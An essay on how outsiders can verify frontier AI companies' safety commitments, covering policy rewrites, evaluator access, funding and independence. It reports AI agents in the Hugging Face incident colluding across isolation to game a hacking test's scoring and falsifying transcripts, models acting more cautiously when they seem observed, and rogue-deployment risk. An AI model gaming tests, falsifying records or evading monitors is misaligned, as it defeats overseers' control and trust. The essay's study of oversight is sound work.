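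A company can keep a safety commitment and still release a dangerous model. Suppose it promises to test every model for the ability to help build a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80%. It runs the test, the model scores 70%, and the company releases it. A compliance reviewer would find nothing wrong, but the threshold may be too high, or the test may have missed what the model can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could fail to detect dangerous capabilities before release.

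Anthropic's current policy requires the company to explain in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The company could report that the risk was high, argue that the benefits outweighed it, obtain the required approvals and proceed. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures would have to conclude that it had kept its commitment.

Missing a deadline may also make an evaluation more informative. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. The company explained that the extra time had let its teams draw out the model's abilities better.

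Compliance is also much easier to judge than adequacy, because reviewers can usually tell from the records whether a test took place. METR tries to judge adequacy in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### When a company rewrites its promise

After missing its three-month limit, Anthropic extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed evaluations. The extension may well have been sensible, but the company responded to a visible breach by loosening the rule.

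A company can also change its commitments before it breaches them. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out, so xAI had not broken a final commitment by releasing Grok 4.

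Google DeepMind had promised that it "will" update its safety cases as it learned more about threats. In the next version of its framework, it wrote that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. It also changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, replacing the example of a doubling in pace with a general reference to substantial acceleration. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They point out that without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is lowering its standards.

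Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite was much more drastic, although the company explained it at length. Anthropic had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the original policy, which said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

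The new version dropped four things:

- The general promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards.
- The company's own commitment to protect its most capable future models from theft by states. This became a recommendation for the whole industry.
- The threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. At that point, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals.
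- The practice of setting safeguards two levels ahead, though Anthropic had never properly defined the higher level.

Anthropic's revised policy kept the existing safeguards and the annual compliance review. It added risk reports and a published list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared."

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. This is broadly right, but the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The current policy still promises delay in two situations involving highly capable models, though Anthropic decides whether either has arisen. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead. The second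 is when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company could not achieve some of the safeguards alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

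On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. On 24 February, it removed the threshold. These events do not show that Anthropic was in breach or that it made the change to avoid one. But after the change, a reviewer who doubted the company's judgement about Opus 4.6 no longer had that rule to test it against.

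Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were also critical of the policy change at first but became more positive, partly because they think an honest account of a company's constraints is better than a promise it would not keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

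The new policy is easier to check in some respects. Anthropic never defined "acceptable levels" of risk precisely enough for a reviewer to measure them, whereas a reviewer can easily tell when a risk report is late. But this is partly because the company now promises less. A pause could have lost it a great deal of money and its competitive position, while a risk report takes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment.

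Anthropic limits how it can revise the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. These rules prevent secret changes, but they don't require advance notice, so the company can still revise the policy when that is convenient.

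Anthropic has already changed the new threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July 2026. In July, it clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough that overall progress held steady. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." A narrower threshold could also mean fewer compulsory outside reviews, because the policy requires one only if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, or if the Trust requests it.

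A company could make its promises harder to escape by giving 90 days' notice before loosening one, or by holding each model to the policy in force when its training began. Reviewers would then have time to report on the old promise before a new one replaced it. Even without such rules, they can compare successive versions of a policy and publish what the company removed, as Stelling and colleagues did.

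### Is it too early to verify safety claims?

Better wording will not help if nobody knows how to measure what a company has promised. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra raises this problem about loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, worries that the talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse."

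She argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from tests of whether their models behave as intended, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. She considers the companies' claims about loss of control too imprecise to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.

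Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about how models might cause harm, look for inventive ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible so that other scientists could reach their own conclusions. Readers could also see which evaluators had done a poor job or been too lenient with a company. She still thinks verification is valuable, and hopes that better evidence will eventually lead to enforceable, industry-wide technical standards.

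This is a strong argument against asking a reviewer to certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against asking a reviewer to check what a company does. When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, the company must send the reviewer its risk report within a week of sending it to the board. The reviewer can establish which day the report arrived without any advance in the science of loss of control. Reviewers can likewise check whether a company published a report on time or gave evaluators the access it had promised.

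Reviewers can also check how much of its own activity a company monitors. Anthropic has set a goal of keeping logs of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems. An evaluator could list the projects under way and count how many have complete logs. Someone would first have to decide which work is critical, and complete logs would not prove that the company would notice a dangerous model. But they would make the research Cotra wants much easier. To learn how often models try to get around their restrictions, a scientist needs the company to have kept records and to let outsiders read them. A reviewer can already check whether the company does both.

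## What evaluators are allowed to see

An evaluator can check whether a company keeps complete logs only if the company gives it access to them. Companies have differed widely in how much access they give. Some evaluators could only send tasks to a model. Others have read confidential documents or interviewed staff, and since March 2026 a few have worked inside the companies.

### Testing a finished model

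Evaluators with the least access send tasks to a finished or nearly finished model and study its responses. METR lists fifteen evaluations of this kind since March 2023. It conducted twelve in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' involvement. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the testers looked at how long the model could work unaided, whether it would deceive people or undermine oversight, and how well it could hack or plan laboratory work.

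These tests are good at showing that a model can do something. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a test network, the model has that ability, even if its developer believed otherwise. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the evaluator may have run out of time or missed the instructions that would have worked.

A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones don't, so testers have lost one way of noticing the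 problem.

### Risks that arise before release

Testing the finished model comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. For example, a model with goals its developers did not intend might start running inside the company without permission or corrupt the training of its successor.

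METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI ran that model and an unreleased one in the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Even if outsiders had tested every OpenAI model before its release, they would not have tested the prototype.

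The danger from an internal model also depends on the precautions around it. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic, but Charnock and colleagues point out that some of its monitors did not run on the tests involved in the incident. An evaluator with access only to the model could not have discovered this.

Training can leave problems that are hard to see in the finished model. In reinforcement learning, a company rewards a model for good outputs and adjusts it to produce more of them. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had made the rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good but is a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Evaluators could find the faulty episodes in the training records, but if they have only the finished model, they might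 find its reasoning reassuring.

### Reading documents and interviewing staff

Evaluators learn more about a company's precautions when they can read its internal documents. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2025, it received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that are not in the public version.

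With this material, an evaluator can compare what a company tells the public with what it believes privately. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the unredacted report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement matched the central estimate but omitted how close it was to two and that the true figure could be higher.

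One weakness of documents is that the company wrote them. A policy may state that monitors cover a certain system, but the evaluator cannot tell from the policy whether somebody switched them off last week. Documents can also be useless without someone to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

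Staff can tell an evaluator which documents matter and which are out of date. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But an employee may be mistaken about a system that another team runs, and may be reluctant to criticise their employer. Interviews are most useful when the evaluator can check the answers.

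### METR's review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the broadest review so far, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It relied mainly on information and models that the companies supplied. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Each also shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving.

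METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to veto. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without any announcement, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began the exercise and dropped out. METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability."

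Because METR covered four companies, it could compare their practices. It noticed, for example, that they differed in how thoroughly they tracked their internal use of computing power. But METR had more evidence about Anthropic's safeguards, because it could also draw on what its own employee had found inside the company, and it had no such findings from the other three. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

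### Working inside the company

An evaluator inside the company can test the systems that staff use. A company could in theory build a copy for outsiders to test remotely, but Charnock and colleagues argue that the outsiders would struggle to verify that it matched the original, especially because companies constantly change their internal systems. METR described one of the flaws its employee found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

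METR has since done similar work at OpenAI, announcing in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring. They also found new vulnerabilities. These are small teams with a narrow task. For example, METR's published account of the Anthropic exercise does not mention testing whether anyone reviewed the monitors' alarms quickly enough to prevent harm.

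An evaluator's conclusions can depend heavily on the terms of a visit, as the investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, so the company invited them back for two days in early August. Their second report noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days with a fuller set.

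The extra visits corrected at least one mistake. The investigators had assumed that a recurring word in the agents' messages was the name of a project stage. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had organised much of the work.

By then they had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the hacking test calculated its scores.

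The investigation had several limits:

- OpenAI set the scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.
- The investigators could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated. They could read what it had written during the attack, but they could not give it the same task under different conditions to test why it had behaved that way.
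- They had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined.
- They had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did that week, but they could say much less about why the model was inclined to do it, and nothing about whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

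### METR at Anthropic

METR's stay at Anthropic was much longer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Much of this evidence concerned the company as a whole, so METR could not have obtained it by testing a model.

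While this study was under way, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff so that METR can carry out continuing risk assessments and publish the results. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Even with "employee-like" access, METR generally cannot see the design of Anthropic's models, because Anthropic withholds it. A team of six will also lack some of the necessary expertise. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role. He also worries that evaluators who share an office with the people they assess go to the Friday drinks, make friends and find it harder to criticise the company.

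### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI has divided the work among four organisations, each with a narrower task, and describes the arrangement as a first phase. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. The table also draws on the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

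| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing or internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away | In the first stage, selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and some researchers |
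| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | The internal activity of models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. A further assessment of monitoring has preliminary agreement | Saved versions of the model, samples of its training and test activity, and monitoring records, all from that one run |
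| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests pick up deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding loopholes in how a task is scored) | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |

All four could learn things that no outsider could find by testing a released model. METR can also set its own priorities within its chosen training run, which matters because the company may not know where its worst problems are.

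But the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

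Mowshowitz accepts that the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement. He points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge, and thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from it. He still welcomes the programme because its assessors are credible and doing valuable work, and nobody was forcing OpenAI to host them.

OpenAI responds that embedded assessment is new and that access will grow. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that it has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can ask the company for a statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive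 tools and models the company's researchers use.

These are reasonable grounds for starting small, but limited access is still not employee-like access. An employee who notices something odd in one training run can look for it in the next, whereas METR's access covers only one run. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions. But Altman set no deadline for his pledge, so OpenAI could keep calling its programme a first phase without clearly breaking its word.

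The restriction on conversations may hinder evaluators the most. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell an evaluator things informally that they would never put through official channels, including concerns they have not raised with management. They list this among the risks to a company's secrets, but it is also one of the best reasons for an outsider checking whether a company keeps its promises to work on site. An employee worried about safety is less likely to mention it to Apollo's team if the team has to tell OpenAI first.

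### Choosing what to examine, for how long and when

Charnock and colleagues set out what they think a company and its evaluators should agree on before an assessment begins. They want assessments to cover at least three subjects: how the company monitors its AI agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development. On monitoring, for example, evaluators would ask how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how reliably they detect harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews the alarms in time to prevent harm.

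Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have access to a company's technical systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers. The company would also have to grant any other request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and it would have to tell the evaluators that reason. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its visit, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Under the recommended rule, OpenAI would have to give Transluce a specific reason for refusing.

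An assessment can last a fixed period, as long as the work requires, or indefinitely. The Hugging Face investigation is a good argument against fixing the length in advance. If the investigators had left after the planned two days, they would have had less complete data and still misunderstood which agent was organising the others. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment, because a company may rebuild its monitoring soon after an evaluator has tested it. Where that is not yet possible, they suggest regular visits of flexible length, with further visits after a serious incident or a major change.

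The timing of a visit matters as much as its length. Charnock and colleagues describe four options: visits by invitation when the company chooses, scheduled visits, visits triggered by particular events, and unannounced visits.

If the company chooses when evaluators visit, the published reports will tend to be too favourable. Suppose a company's monitoring works properly for eight months of the year and fails for the other four, while it is rushing to release a new model. If it invites evaluators only in the good months, every report will be accurate, but anyone who reads them will wrongly conclude that the monitoring works all year. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend to mislead anyone, because managers may put off a visit when everyone is too busy, and those are the weeks when safety precautions are most likely to slip.

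Evaluators can still find problems when a company invites them in. An Anthropic employee proposed the exercise in which METR found vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring. OpenAI invited investigators in soon after an embarrassing intrusion, but Hugging Face had already disclosed it, so keeping them out would not have hidden it. Neither case is strong evidence of what evaluators would have found at a time the company did not choose.

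A company can tidy up before a scheduled visit. A visit triggered by an incident depends on somebody noticing the incident and admitting it was serious. Unannounced visits are the hardest for a company to prepare for, but they would be difficult for evaluators who need company laptops, security checks and permission to enter sensitive systems. Evaluators who work at the company all the time would already have these, and the company could not choose which weeks they saw.

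### Access is not yet evidence

An evaluator could have all of this access and still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. A company's training records, for example, are evidence for a safety claim only if they would probably look different if the claim were false.

Suppose OpenAI gives an evaluator thousands of transcripts in which a model behaves well. The transcripts might look the same if the model behaved well only when it suspected that someone was watching. As Cotra argues, researchers have not settled on a way to tell whether a model would also behave well when it thinks it is unobserved.

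One suggestion is to look at records of ordinary use. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators should sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed, which they could do far more easily from inside the company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this would not help anyone anticipate new problems. Records of ordinary use and constructed tests seem complementary, since the records show what has already gone wrong and the tests can explore situations the model has not yet encountered.

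METR's study of Anthropic shows that evaluators can remain very uncertain even after eleven weeks inside a company. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Bot Mutiny reports that one of the measurements behind this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the data. METR explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. More access would not have fully solved the problem, partly because nobody had a precise way to measure how fast the models were improving.

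Others also need to be able to check an evaluator's work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and to use tests that others can repeat. Repeating a test is difficult when the evidence comes from an internal model that only one evaluator has seen. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the test and report whether it got the same result, even if the public could not see the data.

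### Companies can take the access away

Every arrangement described here depends on the company's consent, so Gyges's objection about METR's authority also applies to METR's access. A company can end an arrangement or, less conspicuously, narrow it by approving fewer employees for interviews, leaving an awkward month out of the scope, or refusing a request for more records. Each Transluce employee who comes to OpenAI's offices also needs OpenAI's approval, though OpenAI says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

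There is evidence that this dependence affects evaluators even when nobody threatens them. In its review of the four companies, METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships had influenced its decisions, including offering companies the right to leave silently and sometimes holding back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this worry affected its judgement as it drafted and edited the report. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports.

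Evaluators depend least on a company's consent when they test a model that anyone can download. METR did not need DeepSeek's permission to evaluate its models, and DeepSeek could not stop it. But such tests reveal almost nothing about what happens inside a company, so this kind of access is the least useful for checking most safety commitments.

An evaluator can at least make it harder for a company to restrict access unnoticed. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to hand over a set of transcripts, readers will know that Transluce asked for them, though not what they contain.

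## Who pays the evaluator and who controls the report

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI allows it to tell readers which requests the company refused. A different agreement might have required Transluce to keep the refusals secret, or to get OpenAI's approval before publishing anything. Publication is the only pressure these evaluators can put on a company, so they lose influence whenever the company controls what they publish.

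Companies often call their evaluators independent. Whether they are depends on the answers to four separate questions:

- Who selects the evaluator?
- Who pays it?
- Who can end its work?
- Who decides what it publishes?

METR, for example, takes no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose it and can tell METR's staff to leave. The table compares METR's position with those of a financial auditor and a bank examiner.

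| | METR at Anthropic | Auditor of a listed US company | Examiner at a US national bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | Anthropic | A committee of the company's independent directors | A federal agency |
| Who pays | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | The company | The agency, from fees it charges all the banks it supervises |
| Who can end the work | Anthropic or METR | The committee or the auditor, and the company must announce it | The agency |
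| Who decides what becomes public | METR, apart from Anthropic's redactions | The auditor writes the opinion and the company must file it | The agency, which keeps most findings confidential |

A company pays its own financial auditor, but since 2002 American law has required independent directors to hire the auditor and set the fee, so that the managers who prepared the accounts do not choose who checks them. AI companies have no such duty when they choose an evaluator.

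### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. By comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

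Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. In the same announcement, it conceded that the money should come from pooled or government sources and explained that neither exists yet. In a pooled scheme, AI companies would pay into a common fund, whose manager would pay the evaluators. An evaluator could then publish a harsh report on Anthropic without risking its next payment. Listed companies in the United States already pay a compulsory pooled fee that supports the board overseeing their auditors. An experiment in India also gives the idea some support, since pollution auditors reported more truthfully after a reform that included paying them from a central fund.

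Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would not help much if each company still chose its own evaluator. Companies might all avoid an evaluator known for harsh reports, however secure the fund was. Whoever ran the fund would also need to assign evaluators to companies, or at least limit companies' freedom to refuse them.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than Anthropic's fee. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on it. Accenture therefore earns money when its clients trust Claude, and an alarming report from its evaluators could frighten those clients.

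Accounting faced this problem a generation ago. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its books and another $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the SEC's rules forbid most business partnerships between an auditor and its client. Under rules like these, Accenture could evaluate Anthropic or run a joint business with it, but not both.

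In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's size gives it an advantage here over a small nonprofit like METR. It can hire far more people and, with revenue of around $70 billion a year, could lose the evaluation contract without much harm. But its evaluation team and the joint business group probably do depend on Anthropic's fee, and the people who run them are the most likely to have a say in how the evaluation goes.

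### METR's funders and friends

METR has no consulting business to protect. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research between August and October, but accepted free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. It spent most of them on analysing data. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth of them is not independent.

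The objection has some force, but METR cannot pay salaries with tokens. The tokens are closer to the office space that a nuclear plant provides for its government inspectors than to a fee. They still give Anthropic some influence, because without them METR would have to buy the same computing power or do less research.

OpenAI says that it offers its outside testers payment, which some decline, and that payment never depends on the results (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025).

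Gyges also traces where METR's donations come from. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI, and Gyges points out that its main funders are investors in Anthropic. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The foundation also supported the research centre from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges writes that METR appears to have mostly cut this tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

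Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. The essay also gives no example of a donor trying to change a METR report. And $10 million is about a seventh of what METR raised in the six months to August, so METR could probably survive without it. The connection is worth disclosing, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's investors control what METR writes.

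The social ties are closer. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of these companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

American rules bar an accountant from auditing a company if the accountant's spouse or partner owns its shares or helps prepare its accounts. They do not specifically forbid friendships, but they include a general test of whether a reasonable investor would doubt the accountant's objectivity. An outsider cannot apply this test to METR because its disclosure omits who knows whom and whether those people work on the reviews. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could do this without a new law or Anthropic's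 consent.

METR would struggle to avoid such ties altogether. Few people can judge whether a frontier model's training has gone wrong, and many of them have worked at the same companies or moved in the same circles. Accenture's consultants probably have fewer friends at Anthropic, but Accenture does far more business with the company. For now, a company looking for an expert evaluator may have to choose between one with social ties to it and one with commercial ties.

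Ownership can also create a conflict. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but an evaluator whose owners might one day sell it to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

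### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On the day that Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on how such arrangements should work, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce. Employees of METR and SecureBio also signed, in a personal capacity. They ask every frontier AI company to meet at least five conditions:

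1. **Independence.** The company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and pays it nothing that depends on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses possible conflicts of interest.
2. **Several evaluators.** The company embeds organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
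3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their findings, their evidence and the terms of their work, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can ask for redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company does not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and they have funding they can count on even if they reach such conclusions.
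5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see.

On any ordinary reading, Accenture fails the condition on other business. The signatories have a stake in this condition, since several run evaluation organisations that might compete with Accenture for the work. But the same rule was introduced in accounting after Enron, when no AI evaluator stood to gain from it.

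The letter does not forbid a company from paying its evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. A contract can meet this condition by promising the same fee for a good report and a bad one, but the evaluator may still fear that a bad report would lose it the next contract. The demand for reliable funding addresses this fear more directly, but meeting it would require the kind of pooled or government money that Anthropic says does not exist.

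The signatories also let the company choose its evaluator. The evaluator must be independent, but the company could choose the most lenient one that qualifies. Embedding several evaluators makes this harder, because a lenient evaluator would have to publish its conclusions alongside those of stricter evaluators who had seen the same company.

Nobody checks whether companies meet the conditions. The signatories want conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", and cite the forum's standard, AEF-1, as an example. METR's review of four companies was among the first evaluations to adopt it. AEF-1 is itself a voluntary commitment, since a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

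### What happens when a company ends the work

A contract between a company and an evaluator should contain an exit clause specifying who can end the work, how much notice they must give, and what the evaluator may publish afterwards. The last of these matters most to the public. Suppose METR discovers a serious problem in March and the company ends the engagement in April. If METR's right to publish ends with the contract, the company can suppress the finding by ending the contract quickly. But the company gains very little, and probably makes people suspicious, if METR can still publish what it learned up to April.

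When a listed American company dismisses its auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company must announce it within four business days. It must also describe any serious disagreements between them over the previous two years and ask the auditor for a public letter stating whether this account is correct. Investors treat such announcements as a warning.

No comparable rule covers AI evaluators. A company can also drop an evaluator by letting its engagement expire. Apollo Research's team has four months at OpenAI, and OpenAI could decline to arrange another visit. Readers would not know whether OpenAI had disliked the findings, preferred another evaluator or lost interest. Companies and evaluators could agree in advance that each would publish its reasons whenever an engagement ended or lapsed, which would be almost no burden for an honest company.

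### Who controls the text

Three terms in these contracts determine how much of an evaluator's work reaches the public. Editorial control is the power to choose the methods, wording and conclusions. A redaction right lets the company remove specified kinds of information from the public report. In a materiality statement, the evaluator says publicly whether the redacted information mattered to its conclusions. An evaluator with full editorial control can still publish very little evidence if the company's redaction right is broad.

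| Arrangement | Can the company stop publication? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator tell readers about this? |
|---|---|---|---|
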